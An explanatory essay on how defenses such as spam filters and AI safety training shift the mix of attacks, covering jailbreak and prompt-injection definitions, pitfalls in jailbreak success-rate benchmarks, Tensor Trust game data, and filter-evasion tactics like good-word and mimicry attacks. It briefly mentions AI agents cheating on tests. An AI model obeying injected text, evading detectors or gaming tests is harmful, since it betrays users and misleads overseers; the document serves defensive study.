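# How Defenses Change the Mix of Attacks Instead of Ending Them

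## What does it mean for a defense to change the mix of attacks?

Spam filters, antivirus programs, social-media moderators and the safety training of AI models are all meant to stop some uses of a system while allowing the rest, but none of them stops every kind of attack equally well. A mail filter may catch nearly all crude prize scams and miss most forged invoices. After a company installs it, fewer scams reach employees, and most of those that do are forged invoices. How often such shifts happen, whether attackers cause them by changing their methods, and how much the defense improves safety are separate questions, though people often argue about them as if they were one.

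An attack is any attempt to get a system to do, or let through, something its operator forbids. A defense is any measure meant to make attacks rarer, less likely to work or less damaging. The attack mix is the share that each kind of attack makes up of a total. Any description of the mix has to specify what is being counted, because the mix among attempts can differ greatly from the mix among successes. Residual attacks are those that still succeed with the defense in place. Some of them are legitimate-looking, meaning that everything the defense can observe about them (the wording, the sender, the files they touch) is also true of ordinary, permitted use.

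NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which a user of an AI system tries to get around restrictions on the model's output, such as its refusals. In a prompt injection, the attacker places text in material that an AI system reads, so that the system acts against its user or operator. This works because a language model receives both instructions and data as text through the same channel. The attacker may never use the system directly and may only control a web page that it later reads, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection. NIST also counts it as prompt injection when a user directly overrides the developer's instructions, so the two categories partly overlap.

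### What a success rate measures

Defenses are usually scored by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted attacks in a test that succeed. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published ASRs often count goals instead of attempts, so a harmful request counts as a success if any one of many tries works. If each try works independently with probability p, at least one of K tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance over 392 tries. In one real comparison, a jailbreak method that got 392 responses per request scored 89%, while its rival got one final response per request and scored 31%.

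An attack's ASR also depends on how success is defined. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models and scored the answers in several ways. Translating requests into less widely spoken languages had an ASR of 96.0% when success meant only that the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, but 2.7% when another model graded whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read the 50 answers that one scorer had selected from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

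Some models also give unsafe answers without an attack, so *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) pairs each ASR with the rate of unsafe responses to the unmodified requests. Many attacks come in families of variants with different settings, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that one ASR is incomplete without the spread of results across those variants.

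A defense can reach an attack success rate (ASR) of zero by blocking everything, so the ASR should be reported with the false positive rate, the share of legitimate messages, files or requests that the defense blocks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), a paper on stopping AI agents from cheating on tests, reports how many valid solutions the hardened test still accepts, on the grounds that a defense that rejects valid work is useless.

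### An identity for harm

Even a well-measured ASR leaves out how many attacks arrive and how much damage each one does. A simple piece of accounting puts them back:

total harm = the sum, over kinds of attack, of (attempts × success rate × harm per success)

Security analysts have long used a cruder version, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. FEMA's *Definition of Risk* gives this formula, and McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007) call it a common expression for security risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year, and modeled nine kinds of cyberattack on that basis. They estimated that AI raised the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, to different degrees in different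 scenarios, with no single factor dominating. The estimates came from experts and from language models playing experts, so they are uncertain, but they are a reason not to watch the success rate alone.

The overall ASR is an average of the success rates for each kind of attack, weighted by how often people attempt that kind. It can therefore change when the mix of attempts changes, even if the defense works as well as before against every kind.

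A large set of real attacks shows how much the mix depends on what one counts. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guarded a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model and tried to break into one another's accounts by submitting text. The game logged every attempt, including failures, and showed players the full text of each attack against them. The researchers sorted about 300,000 attacks by where the attacker got the text.

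| Origin of the attack text | Share of attempts | Share of successes | Share of money taken | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker had earlier received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% | 23.4% | 16.4% |
| Attacker had earlier received a near-copy | 10.7% | 14.8% | 25.8% | 8.7% |
| Attacker was the first known user | 74.5% | 48.1% | 41.9% | 4.1% |
| Others had used it before; source unknown | 5.9% | 13.8% | 8.8% | 14.6% |

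Three-quarters of the attempts used new texts, and most of those failed. Texts that the attacker had once received made up less than a tenth of attempts but nearly a quarter of successes. A successful near-copy took about 2.7 times as much money as a successful text of unknown source. The overall success rate was about 6%. Without the attempts that used new texts, it would have been about 13%, even though every account would have been just as well defended.

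A defense can act on any of the three factors. Filters and refusals lower the success rate. Bans, fees and the threat of prosecution lower the number of attempts if they work as intended. Backups and payment limits reduce what the attacker gains or the victim loses, though they don't stop the intrusion or fraud itself.

Problems arise when someone uses the identity to forecast. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) estimates the risk from an AI assistant as the expected number of attempts, times the average chance of success, times the expected damage per success. In this model, safeguards lower the chance of success because getting each harmful request past them takes extra time, so a given amount of effort achieves less. The model assumes that the number of attempts per year is fixed, and that would-be attackers make the same requests in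 the same order as they would without safeguards. It therefore leaves out people who are deterred from starting, new attackers, and attackers who try a different route. The paper acknowledges that some of its assumptions are false and argues that a developer can choose conservative ones.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) explains why it is risky to hold one factor fixed while changing another when the other side can think. Suppose an attacker strikes only on days when the chance of success is above some threshold. A patient attacker sets a high threshold and so strikes rarely and usually succeeds, while an impatient one strikes often and usually fails. The number of attacks and the success rate therefore both depend on the attacker's choice of threshold. The identity always holds for past attacks, but a forecast based on it is only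 as good as the guess about how attackers will respond.

### Selection, displacement, exit and entry

An imaginary company receives 1,000 scam emails a week, of which 900 are crude prize notices and 100 are forged invoices. An email counts as successful if it reaches an inbox, and without a filter, they all do. The company then installs a filter that blocks 95% of the prize notices and 10% of the invoices.

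Suppose first that no scammer notices. The same 1,000 emails arrive, and 45 prize notices and 90 invoices get through. Invoices have gone from a tenth of the successes to two-thirds, even though fewer of them got through than before. This is selection. The mix of successes changes because the defense blocks some kinds of attack more than others, not because any attacker has changed behavior.

Now suppose the scammers do notice, and those behind 400 of the prize notices start forging invoices instead. This is displacement, a switch to another method, target, time or place because of the defense. The company now receives 500 prize notices and 500 forged invoices, and 450 of the invoices get through.

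Exit happens when most of the prize-notice senders give up instead, so that only 100 of their emails still arrive alongside the usual 100 invoices. In entry, the old senders carry on as before, but newcomers hear that forged invoices work on this company and send 800 more of them.

| Case | Prize notices sent → delivered | Invoices sent → delivered | Invoices among attempts | Invoices among successes | All successes |
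|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 900 → 900 | 100 → 100 | 10% | 10% | 1,000 |
| Selection only | 900 → 45 | 100 → 90 | 10% | 67% | 135 |
| Displacement | 500 → 25 | 500 → 450 | 50% | 95% | 475 |
| Exit | 100 → 5 | 100 → 90 | 50% | 95% | 95 |
| Entry | 900 → 45 | 900 → 810 | 50% | 95% | 855 |

The numbers in the last three rows were chosen so that displacement, exit and entry produce the same mix among both attempts and successes, and the same ASR, 47.5%. Yet nine times as many scams reach the company's inboxes after entry as after exit. An analyst who saw only the percentages could not tell exit, the best outcome in the table, from entry, the worst outcome with a filter in place.

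Real cases will usually combine these. Criminologists, who have studied the matter longest, also recognize a welcome effect called diffusion of benefits, in which offenses that the measure was not aimed at also fall. Guerette's *Analyzing Crime Displacement & Diffusion* calls it the opposite of displacement. A guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that the two appear about equally often in evaluations that looked for them, so switching should not be assumed.

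Entry is hard to find, even where it seems likely. In Tensor Trust, a player who lost money to an attack could read the winning text and copy it. In 45% of breaches whose victim came back within a week, the victim used the attack on someone else within that week. But Chen and colleagues found that the copying came from players who were already attacking. Of 3,244 attackers, only 77 had received an attack before making their first, and just six began with a text they had received.

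### Three claims that can come apart

The claim that defenses merely reshape attacks can mean that blocked attackers usually switch to something else, that those who switch move toward methods that look legitimate, or that a falling attack success rate (ASR) therefore overstates the gain in safety. Evidence for one of these claims should not be treated as evidence for all three.

Attackers could switch without becoming any harder to tell from ordinary users, for example by sending the same prize notices to a company with no filter. Most attackers could also quit while the few who persist all turn to forged invoices, so that attacks drift toward legitimate-looking methods even though few attackers switch. Even without any adaptation, the failure rate could make the defense look better than it is if the filter mostly removes scams that cost victims little and leaves those that cost them a lot.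 The failure rate could also understate the defense's benefit if attackers switch to legitimate-looking methods that earn them very little.

Defenders often lack the data to tell these apart. They need counts of attempts as well as successes, because they can't distinguish selection from displacement using successes alone. Ideally the counts would track individual attackers, since 400 fewer prize notices and 400 more invoices might mean that one group switched, or that one group left and another arrived. Even these counts would miss people who gave up before trying.

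They also need a comparison group of similar targets that did not adopt the defense over the same period. If forged invoices are spreading everywhere, a rise at one company is not evidence that its filter caused the change.

Defenders also need a measure of harm that does not come from the defense itself. A filter's log records only what the filter recognized. Attacks that look legitimate are the most likely to be missing, so a defender who relies on the log will undercount the attacks in dispute. Customers' reported losses or a bank's transfer records would be better.

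Tensor Trust comes unusually close to having all of this, although it was a game, played in 2023 and early 2024, mostly against models that are now old. The game recorded every attempt, who made it and how much money moved. After robbed players changed their defense, the success rate of further attacks on them from the same family (near-copies of the text that had robbed them) fell from 52% to 22%. Against other players over the same intervals, those families succeeded 25% and then 26% of the time, so the attacks had not become less effective in general. In the 203 breaches where Chen and colleagues could make the full comparison, the success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the player who had changed defense than against the others (margin of error about 13 to 36 points).

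That is good evidence that the repairs worked against the attack that prompted them. It is not evidence about displacement, because the measure follows one family of texts and doesn't count attacks from a different family that an attacker moved on to. The raw counts of attempts don't settle much either. The researchers logged 913 of these repeat attacks before the repairs and 9,907 after, but players typically made the repair within about three hours of the breach, while the "after" period ran for the rest of the week.

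## Why do attackers move toward what legitimate users do?

When a defense blocks one method of attack, attackers have a reason to switch only if another method still pays. The simplest model of their choice compares methods by expected profit:

profit per attempt = (chance of success × value of a success) − cost of the attempt

The attacker uses whichever method has the highest profit, or gives up if they all lose money.

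Suppose a scammer can send either an overt scam or a disguised one. An overt scam costs 1 to send and earns 10 if it works. A disguised scam costs 2 and earns only 6, because the scammer can't ask for as much in a message that has to pass for ordinary business. A new filter then cuts the overt scam's chance of success from 60% to 5% but doesn't affect disguised scams.

| Method | Value | Cost | Success, before → after | Profit, before → after |
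|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 10 | 1 | 60% → 5% | 5 → −0.5 |
| Disguised | 6 | 2 | 50% → 50% | 1 → 1 |
| Disguised, if disguise costs more | 6 | 4 | 50% → 50% | −1 → −1 |

Before the filter, the scammer sends overt scams. Afterwards, the scammer switches to disguised ones, or quits if disguise costs 4. At the lower cost of disguise, overt scams remain the better choice until their success rate drops below 20%. If the filter cut that rate only to 25%, the scammer would keep sending overt scams and fail more often.

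The switch also makes the attack success rate (ASR) hard to interpret. A test that used only overt scams would show it falling from 60% to 5%. The scammer's own success rate falls only to 50%, but this understates the filter's effect, because the average take per attempt halves, from 6 to 3, and the scammer's profit falls by four-fifths.

### Why the switch has a direction

The formula doesn't require the second method to resemble legitimate use. That part of the argument depends on which messages the defender can block without harming legitimate users. The defender can safely block a kind of message that no legitimate user ever sends. But blocking messages that customers send every day would cause serious disruption, so the defender has to be lenient with them, and an attacker can evade the defense most easily by sending something similar.

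Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, give the example of malware that sends spam from infected computers. A detector raises an alarm when a computer sends more than a certain number of emails. The attacker can slow the malware down to stay under the limit, and the defender can't lower the limit much further without flagging legitimate users who send a lot of email. The two sides may settle at a point where the malware sends as much email as one of those users.

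A more general version comes from Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*. In their model, a user is an attacker with probability p and otherwise a normal user, whose behavior follows a known distribution. The attacker chooses a pattern of behavior, and at the same time the defender chooses which patterns to flag. The attacker earns a reward that depends on the pattern and pays a penalty if caught. The defender's interests are the reverse, except that the defender also pays for false alarms. They then look for Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone. In equilibrium, for any pattern that the defender flags sometimes but not always,

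share of attacks using the pattern = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ penalty for being caught) × share of normal use

Only the last term varies from pattern to pattern, so attackers copy the relative frequencies of normal use. The defender would do better to always flag a pattern if attackers used it more often than the formula gives, and to never flag it if they used it less often. Suppose one user in ten is an attacker and the loss from a false alarm is a tenth of the penalty. The multiplier is then 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, so a pattern that makes up 20% of normal use makes up 18% of attacks.

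Attackers in this model copy only the most rewarding patterns, so they come to resemble the legitimate users who produce those patterns rather than typical users. If no legitimate user produces a pattern, the defender flags it whenever attackers would use it, so attackers avoid it unless it is the most rewarding pattern of all.

The model assumes that attackers keep their reward even when caught, which fits a malicious app that makes money before the app store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues say that this assumption does not fit a spam filter, since a blocked message earns the spammer nothing.

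### Spam filtering as a game

The formal study of such contests in machine learning goes back to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which models a game between a spam filter, called Classifier, and a spammer, called Adversary. Classifier starts with a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word in a message. The filter is trained on mail that nobody has tampered with. Adversary finds the lowest-cost set of changes that would get each spam message past this filter, and makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth. Classifier then switches to a new filter that accounts for these changes. Both sides have full information about each other's costs and gains, but Adversary assumes that the original filter is still in place.

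The test used 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. The adversary could add up to 20 words to each spam message. The original filter missed 94 spam messages before the additions and all 481 after them. The new filter missed 93. It also blocked no legitimate messages, while the original filter blocked two. This is because when spammers alter their messages, fewer of them look like ordinary spam, so a message that does is more likely to be legitimate.

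When Adversary instead replaced words with synonyms, the original filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164. Fewer of these disguised messages got past the original filter, but the new filter caught a smaller share of those that did.

In the same experiment, protecting legitimate users let more spam through. With unaltered spam, the original filter missed 94 spam messages when the researchers counted a wrongly blocked message as 10 times as bad as a missed spam, and 165 when they counted it as 1,000 times as bad.

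Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds, with the spammer adding words in each one, and the two sides never reached an equilibrium. Once the spammer used an innocent word heavily, the filter began to treat it as a sign of spam. The spammer then dropped the word, and it looked innocent again. Attackers who imitate legitimate users can therefore change what looks legitimate.

### How much does the attacker need to know?

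Real spammers don't know a filter's exact settings. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* calls the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and shows that attackers can learn enough to evade filters that score a message by adding up weights. Their companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measures how much this knowledge helps spammers who add words typical of legitimate email. The defender first sets a fixed filter, and the spammer then responds, either with no feedback or after sending test messages to see which get through.

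They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. Both filters give each word a weight, but the maximum entropy filter sets its weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through. Where the result depended on which collection of English text supplied the words, the table gives the best result for the spammer.

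| How the spammer chose words | Test messages (naive Bayes / maximum entropy) | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | none | backfired | backfired |
| Most common in ordinary English | none | 898 | 845 |
| Much more common in ordinary English than in spam | none | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by testing | 3,083 / 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
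| Best words found by testing | 61,982 / 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

Adding random words to spam made it look more suspicious because earlier spammers had already done the same. A spammer with no access to the filter could do fairly well by comparing public collections of text to choose words, and one with access needed at most a few dozen words. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter when nobody was attacking it, but it was easier to defeat by testing. How well a filter caught ordinary spam therefore did not indicate how well it would withstand spammers who adapted.

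Good words stopped working once the defender retrained the filter. Before retraining, the filters blocked between 63% and almost 100% less spam when the simulated spammers added words found by testing, depending on the filter and the list. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on examples of the attack, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had before it. But the spammers kept drawing from the same list of 1,000 words, so the experiment tests only one response by the defender. Lowd and Meek say they assume, and hope, that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

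### Mimicry inside a computer

Intruders face a similar problem after they have broken into a computer. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied detectors that monitor the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. The defender first records the short sequences of requests the program makes in normal use. An intruder who has taken control of the program then tries to do damage using only sequences in that record. Wagner and Soto assume that the intruder knows how the detector works and has a good approximation of the record, since copies of the same software behave similarly on different machines.

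Their main result is a precise condition for evasion. Take the set of all sequences that the detector accepts as normal, and the set of all sequences that achieve the intruder's goal. An undetected attack exists if and only if the two sets overlap. The intruder can enlarge the second set by padding an attack with harmless requests, while the defender can shrink the first with a stricter record. The condition concerns only what the detector observes, so two actions with very different effects can be identical to it. (A later section covers the statistical limit on telling such cases apart.)

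They tested the idea on one published attack against a file server. No version could avoid detection, even with padding, because some of the steps never occurred in the server's normal use. After removing those steps, they found a version that the detector would accept and that would do similar harm, though the intruder would give up live control of the machine. Finding it took a few hours. They checked this version against the detector's record but didn't run it. A test of one attack on one system shows that mimicry is possible, but not how often intruders could manage it.

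### Strategic classification

In the models so far, everyone who tries to get past the filter is an enemy. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) drops that assumption. A player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A second player, Contestant, sees the rule and may alter what Jury observes, at a cost. Jury wants to classify people by what they were like before any alteration. It knows what alterations cost but may have to learn whom to accept from labeled examples.

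"Strategic Classification" gives the example of a school that notices children from homes with many books do better and starts admitting pupils on that basis. Parents can then buy books. More generally, Contestant, the party being classified, changes an input only if acceptance is worth more than the money or effort the change takes.

For a broad class of cost functions, Jury's best rule is to set a bar on whatever is costly to fake and raise it by the amount people would be willing to fake. Suppose each extra point on a score costs $1 and acceptance is worth $2. If Jury wants to accept everyone whose true score is above 10, it should set the bar at 12. Only people above 10 will find it worthwhile to reach that bar. The rule sorts everyone correctly, but an honest applicant with a score of 11 now has to pay for an extra point that means nothing. Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient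 algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy for this class. For cost functions in general, even finding a close approximation is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

They also tested the approach on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. A spammer can change the number of words or capital letters in a review with almost no effort. Removing a link or a phone number is just as easy, but it defeats the purpose of the spam. A classifier built around these differences beat a standard one when simulated spammers changed their reviews even slightly to evade detection. It still did so when the assumptions about how much each change would burden a spammer were somewhat wrong. The researchers based those assumptions on their own judgment, though, and did not test how real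 spammers would respond to the classifier.

Later work relaxes the assumptions about what each side knows. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), people's costs differ and the defender doesn't know them, so it has to learn over many rounds how people respond. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines defenders who keep the rule secret and finds that such a defender can make mistakes by planning as if people knew the rule.

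### When attackers don't follow the model

Attackers don't always need to look legitimate. Some detectors only check for the marks of known attacks, and Wagner and Soto consider these trivial to evade by varying an attack slightly. The variant can look nothing like normal use as long as it lacks those marks. But once defenders find it, they can usually block it with little disruption to legitimate users. Attackers should therefore have the most reason to imitate legitimate behavior where defenders update quickly or block whatever is unfamiliar.

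Many attackers are also less informed, or less energetic, than the attackers in these games. Developing a new method usually has a one-off cost, which the scammer example left out. If the disguise cost 1,000 to develop and then earned 1 per attempt, the scammer would need 1,000 attempts to break even. If the filter still let through 15% of overt scams, each overt attempt would earn 0.5 on average, and switching to the disguise would take 2,000 attempts to pay off.

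Data on real attacks suggest that such costs matter. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue that attackers delay new exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, because developing one has a large fixed cost. Their model predicts that mass attackers will mostly use one flaw per version of a program, prefer easily exploited flaws and be slow to adopt new ones, and they found all three patterns in a large set of recorded attacks. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier study of more than a million computers, found that attackers took two years to replace an exploit. This is much slower than the instant best response in the games, but the finding concerns mass attacks and is only weak evidence about an intruder with one valuable target.

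Disguise can also make an attack much less worthwhile. Malware earns less per infected machine if it sends only as much email as a busy person would, and spam messages padded with 900 words are slow to send in bulk. Testing a filter also takes time. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but say that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

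Defenders can deliberately raise these costs by relying on features that are hard to fake. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues give the example of loan applicants who falsely claim to own a home. Making the claim on a form costs nothing, but faking it becomes expensive if the lender checks. In the scammer example, such a check could raise the cost of disguise from 2 to 4, which would make the scammer quit.

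## How did spam and phishing change as filters improved?

In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) described a filter that learned from his own email how strongly each word suggested spam. It missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones. Graham wrote that most earlier defenses had worked like pesticides that leave behind a resistant strain of bugs. He thought spammers could beat a filter like his only by making their messages look like the recipient's ordinary mail. He predicted that the "spam of the future" would be a casual line, such as "Hey there. Thought you should check out the following", and a link.

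He also hoped that such bland messages would sell too little to be worth sending. He estimated that spam drew at most 15 responses per million messages. A few months later, in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham (2002) predicted that spammers would give up, rather than just change their messages, if everyone's filter worked as well as his.

Another programmer, John Graham-Cumming, made a similar forecast in October 2003. The blog Boing Boing quoted him as expecting "an enormous drop in HTML spam", more "text-based and chatty" messages, and a higher volume of spam as spammers sent out variants. Spammers were using HTML, the code that controls the layout of web pages and many emails, to hide words from filters. In a talk, Graham-Cumming (2003) showed a message that used a table to print its text in vertical strips, so a filter reading the code would find only fragments of words.

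Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, soon reported that, as he had predicted, he now regularly received spam that was just a short note with a link. His filter caught nearly all of these notes, but they made up most of the 0.3% of spam that it missed. Cruder disguises such as misspellings backfired. The filter gave "Viagra" a 98.48% probability of indicating spam and "V1agra" 99.98%, because almost nobody writes the second spelling in legitimate mail. Graham thought the only trick likely to work was rewriting a sales pitch in innocent language. He thought spammers' software couldn't do this because "it would take AI", but language models can now do it in seconds.

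Graham was describing one mailbox, and other people's filters missed other kinds of spam. In December 2003, a user of the SpamBayes filter reported a wave of "spam of the future", nonsensical English sentences with a link, which the filter rated as very unlikely to be spam. Peters (2003), in *More "spam of the future" lately?*, replied that Graham had predicted chatty messages, "not reams of nonsense". The nonsense messages were closer to the good-word attacks described earlier, which can fool a filter without resembling a friend's message.

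HTML spam took longer to decline than Graham-Cumming's forecast suggested. In *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, Wang, Irani and Pu examined 5.1 million messages from the Spam Archive, which has collected spam since 1998 using spam traps, addresses that receive almost only spam because nobody uses them for real correspondence. The share of messages containing HTML pages peaked in 2003, 2007 and 2009 before falling. In *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*, Betts, Biddle and colleagues (2024) later found that about 5.0 million of the archive's 8.3 million messages from 2003 to 2018 had no HTML for the recipient's email program to display. Plain text became common, but a plain-text message can still be an obvious advertisement.

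Many spammers don't seem to have adapted. For American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (2007), Brian Hayes read about 10,000 spam messages and found 113 spellings of "Viagra". He then counted each spelling in the 88,324 spam messages he had received over three years. The ordinary spellings were by far the most common. His filter sent nearly all the messages to the junk folder, whatever the spelling.

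### Six filters and twelve years of spam

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, using SpamAssassin, a free filter made up of hundreds of rules. Each rule checks for one feature, such as a disguised drug name, and adds points to a message's score. The filter usually treats a message as spam if it scores more than 5 points. Developers add rules in each new release and remove those that no longer seem useful.

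The researchers ran each of six filter releases, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million messages that the Spam Archive had collected between 1998 and 2010. This let them see how a 2003 filter would have handled spam from 2008, and how later filters would have handled older spam. They turned off the rules that rely on lists of known spam sources because they couldn't recover the lists' past contents.

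Guerra and colleagues first counted how many of each release's new rules the average message matched in each year. For every release except the last, which was too recent to judge, the number peaked around the year of release and then fell. It fell more slowly for the 2002 release than for the others. They conclude that spammers notice when a filter detects their methods and rely on them less.

The best release for each message was defined as the one with the most matching rules. Release 3.2.0, which came out in January 2007, was the best ruleset for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

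That could be a very fast reaction by spammers, but it has two other possible explanations. Developers write rules by studying recent spam, so a new release should fit the previous year's spam best even if no spammer responds to it. Spam also changes as products and campaigns come and go. The study has no comparison group of spamming methods that the developers knew about but chose not to detect, so it can't distinguish a reaction to the filter from ordinary turnover.

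The other explanation is a change in the archive itself. Wang and colleagues report that its volume spiked in 2006 because one spam trap accepted mail for any address at its domain. The trap received growing amounts of spam, mostly duplicates, and the archive's owner disabled it after 2006. Guerra and colleagues noticed that the 2006 spam had "some peculiarities" and inferred that spammers had quickly abandoned them. But some of that spam may have come from the trap, so the peculiarities could have disappeared from the archive because the owner disabled it.

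The researchers also sorted the messages into four groups according to which releases caught them.

| Share of all messages | How the six releases handled them |
|---|---|
| 41% | All caught most of them, and the newest two caught at least 97% |
| 36% | The first three caught 7% or less, and the last two about 99% or more |
| 12% | Only the newest release caught them reliably |
| 11% | No release caught more than a third |

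The spam that got past every filter release came mainly from before 2002, whereas most of it should have been recent if filters had steadily pushed spammers toward better disguises. Guerra and colleagues suggest that earlier filters had nearly wiped out this kind of spam, so developers no longer kept rules for it. Its share was rising slightly again by the end of the study. Removing old rules can therefore make an old attack work again.

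The second group, which the 2007 release was the first to detect well, still made up almost half of all spam in 2010. For three years, those spammers had kept using methods that SpamAssassin could easily recognize. They may have had old software or been making enough money from people with weaker filters.

### Extinction and co-existence

Averages over a whole ruleset hide large differences between spamming methods. In 2006, Pu and Webb tracked how often spam in an archive matched each of SpamAssassin's tests over time. They described two main patterns: extinction, in which a method declines to zero or nearly zero, and co-existence, in which spammers keep using a method even though filters can detect it. They classed methods with a more erratic history as complex.

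Guerra and colleagues compared how common each method was before and after the filter release that first detected it, and found examples of both main patterns.

| Feature of the message | Release year | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Fake identifier in the style of Microsoft Outlook | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
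| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a suspicious name | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Sending computer gives no domain name | 2009 | 3% | 9% |

The first three changes are consistent with spam coming to look more like ordinary mail, which rarely has invalid dates or subject lines in capitals. But spammers also used more illegal characters in subject lines after SpamAssassin began looking for them, which doesn't fit that pattern because ordinary mail rarely has them either.

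Five of the ten persistent methods the researchers list concern the name a computer gives when it connects to deliver mail. In 2002, Graham guessed that spammers would find it harder to make this kind of technical information look innocent than to change the message. But spammers were also moving to networks of hijacked computers during these years, which could have made odd computer names more common regardless of filtering.

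Timing is also a problem for the clearest case of a spam technique dying out. Pu and Webb argued that spammers stopped disguising words with HTML because filters had learned to detect the trick. Guerra and colleagues say SpamAssassin's history supports this, since release 3.0.0 was the first to include rules against the trick. But the decline began at the end of 2003 and that release came out in June 2004, so the release can't have started the decline, though another filter may have.

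In 2008, Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends* repeated Pu and Webb's analysis with 169,274 messages from two mail systems in South Africa. One was a personal server and the other served about 3,000 school users.

| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 48% | 51% |
| Co-existence | 13% | 31% |
| Complex | 39% | 18% |

About half of the methods became extinct in both studies, but Irwin and Friedman say that differences between the studies severely limit the comparison. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact criteria for extinction, so Irwin and Friedman had to create their own. Under their formula, a method could count as extinct if it had never been common or if it did not appear in the final month. The two studies also used different versions of SpamAssassin.

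Another limitation is that all of these studies can only track methods that SpamAssassin's developers had written a rule for. If a spammer switched from a fake Outlook identifier to a plain, polite message, the studies would show that the identifier had disappeared but not what had replaced it.

### Invoices with a phone number

A more recent test comes from phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords, money or personal information. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.9 million distinct phishing emails that members of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, reported between June 2025 and June 2026. A language model labeled each email's theme, the action it requested and any organization it impersonated. Its labels closely matched those of two human researchers on a sample of 1,000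 emails.

Most of these emails (73.0%) still take the traditional approach of asking the recipient to click on a link, and only 13.6% ask for contact by phone or a messaging service. Among invoice lures, however, 59% ask for this kind of contact. These emails typically say that the victim has paid for something expensive and give a number to call to cancel the charge.

That collection covers only 13 months, so the researchers looked for a longer trend in the Nazario corpus, an older and much smaller collection of phishing emails. In that corpus, requests for offline contact rose from 6.7% of invoice lures in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. Much of the change came in the last year, when requests to click on a link fell from 54.1% to 33.6%. These figures all come from one collection, so the trend can't be a result of comparing two different ones. In 2025, when the two collections overlap, their invoice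 lures contained similar requests, which suggests that the shift was not peculiar to the smaller one.

Using a phone number instead of a link helps invoice scammers avoid filters, which can compare a link with a list of known phishing sites or open it to see what is there. Graham argued in 2003 that filters should concentrate on links because they were the hardest part of a spam message to change, but these scammers don't need links. Lists of bad phone numbers might not help much. Park and colleagues found 44,344 different numbers in PDF attachments, and the ten most common appeared in only 10.7% of the PDFs that contained a number.

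Some attackers also move their story from the message body to an attached PDF. About 4.8% of the emails had a PDF attached, and in 79% of these, the PDF contained a request that was missing from the body. The body sometimes contained only the recipient's name, so a filter that checked only that text would have had almost nothing to judge. Nearly two-thirds of all the PDFs followed the same formula, an invoice in a well-known company's name with a request to call or send a message.

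In every year from 2015 to 2025, at least 90.2% of lures about the victim's account still asked for a click. Only the wording changed, from problems with a mailbox to threats that the victim would lose photos and files stored online. The attackers' goal probably explains why better link filters didn't push them toward phone calls. A scammer can collect a fake invoice over the phone, but the easiest way to steal a password is still to have the victim type it into a fake login page.

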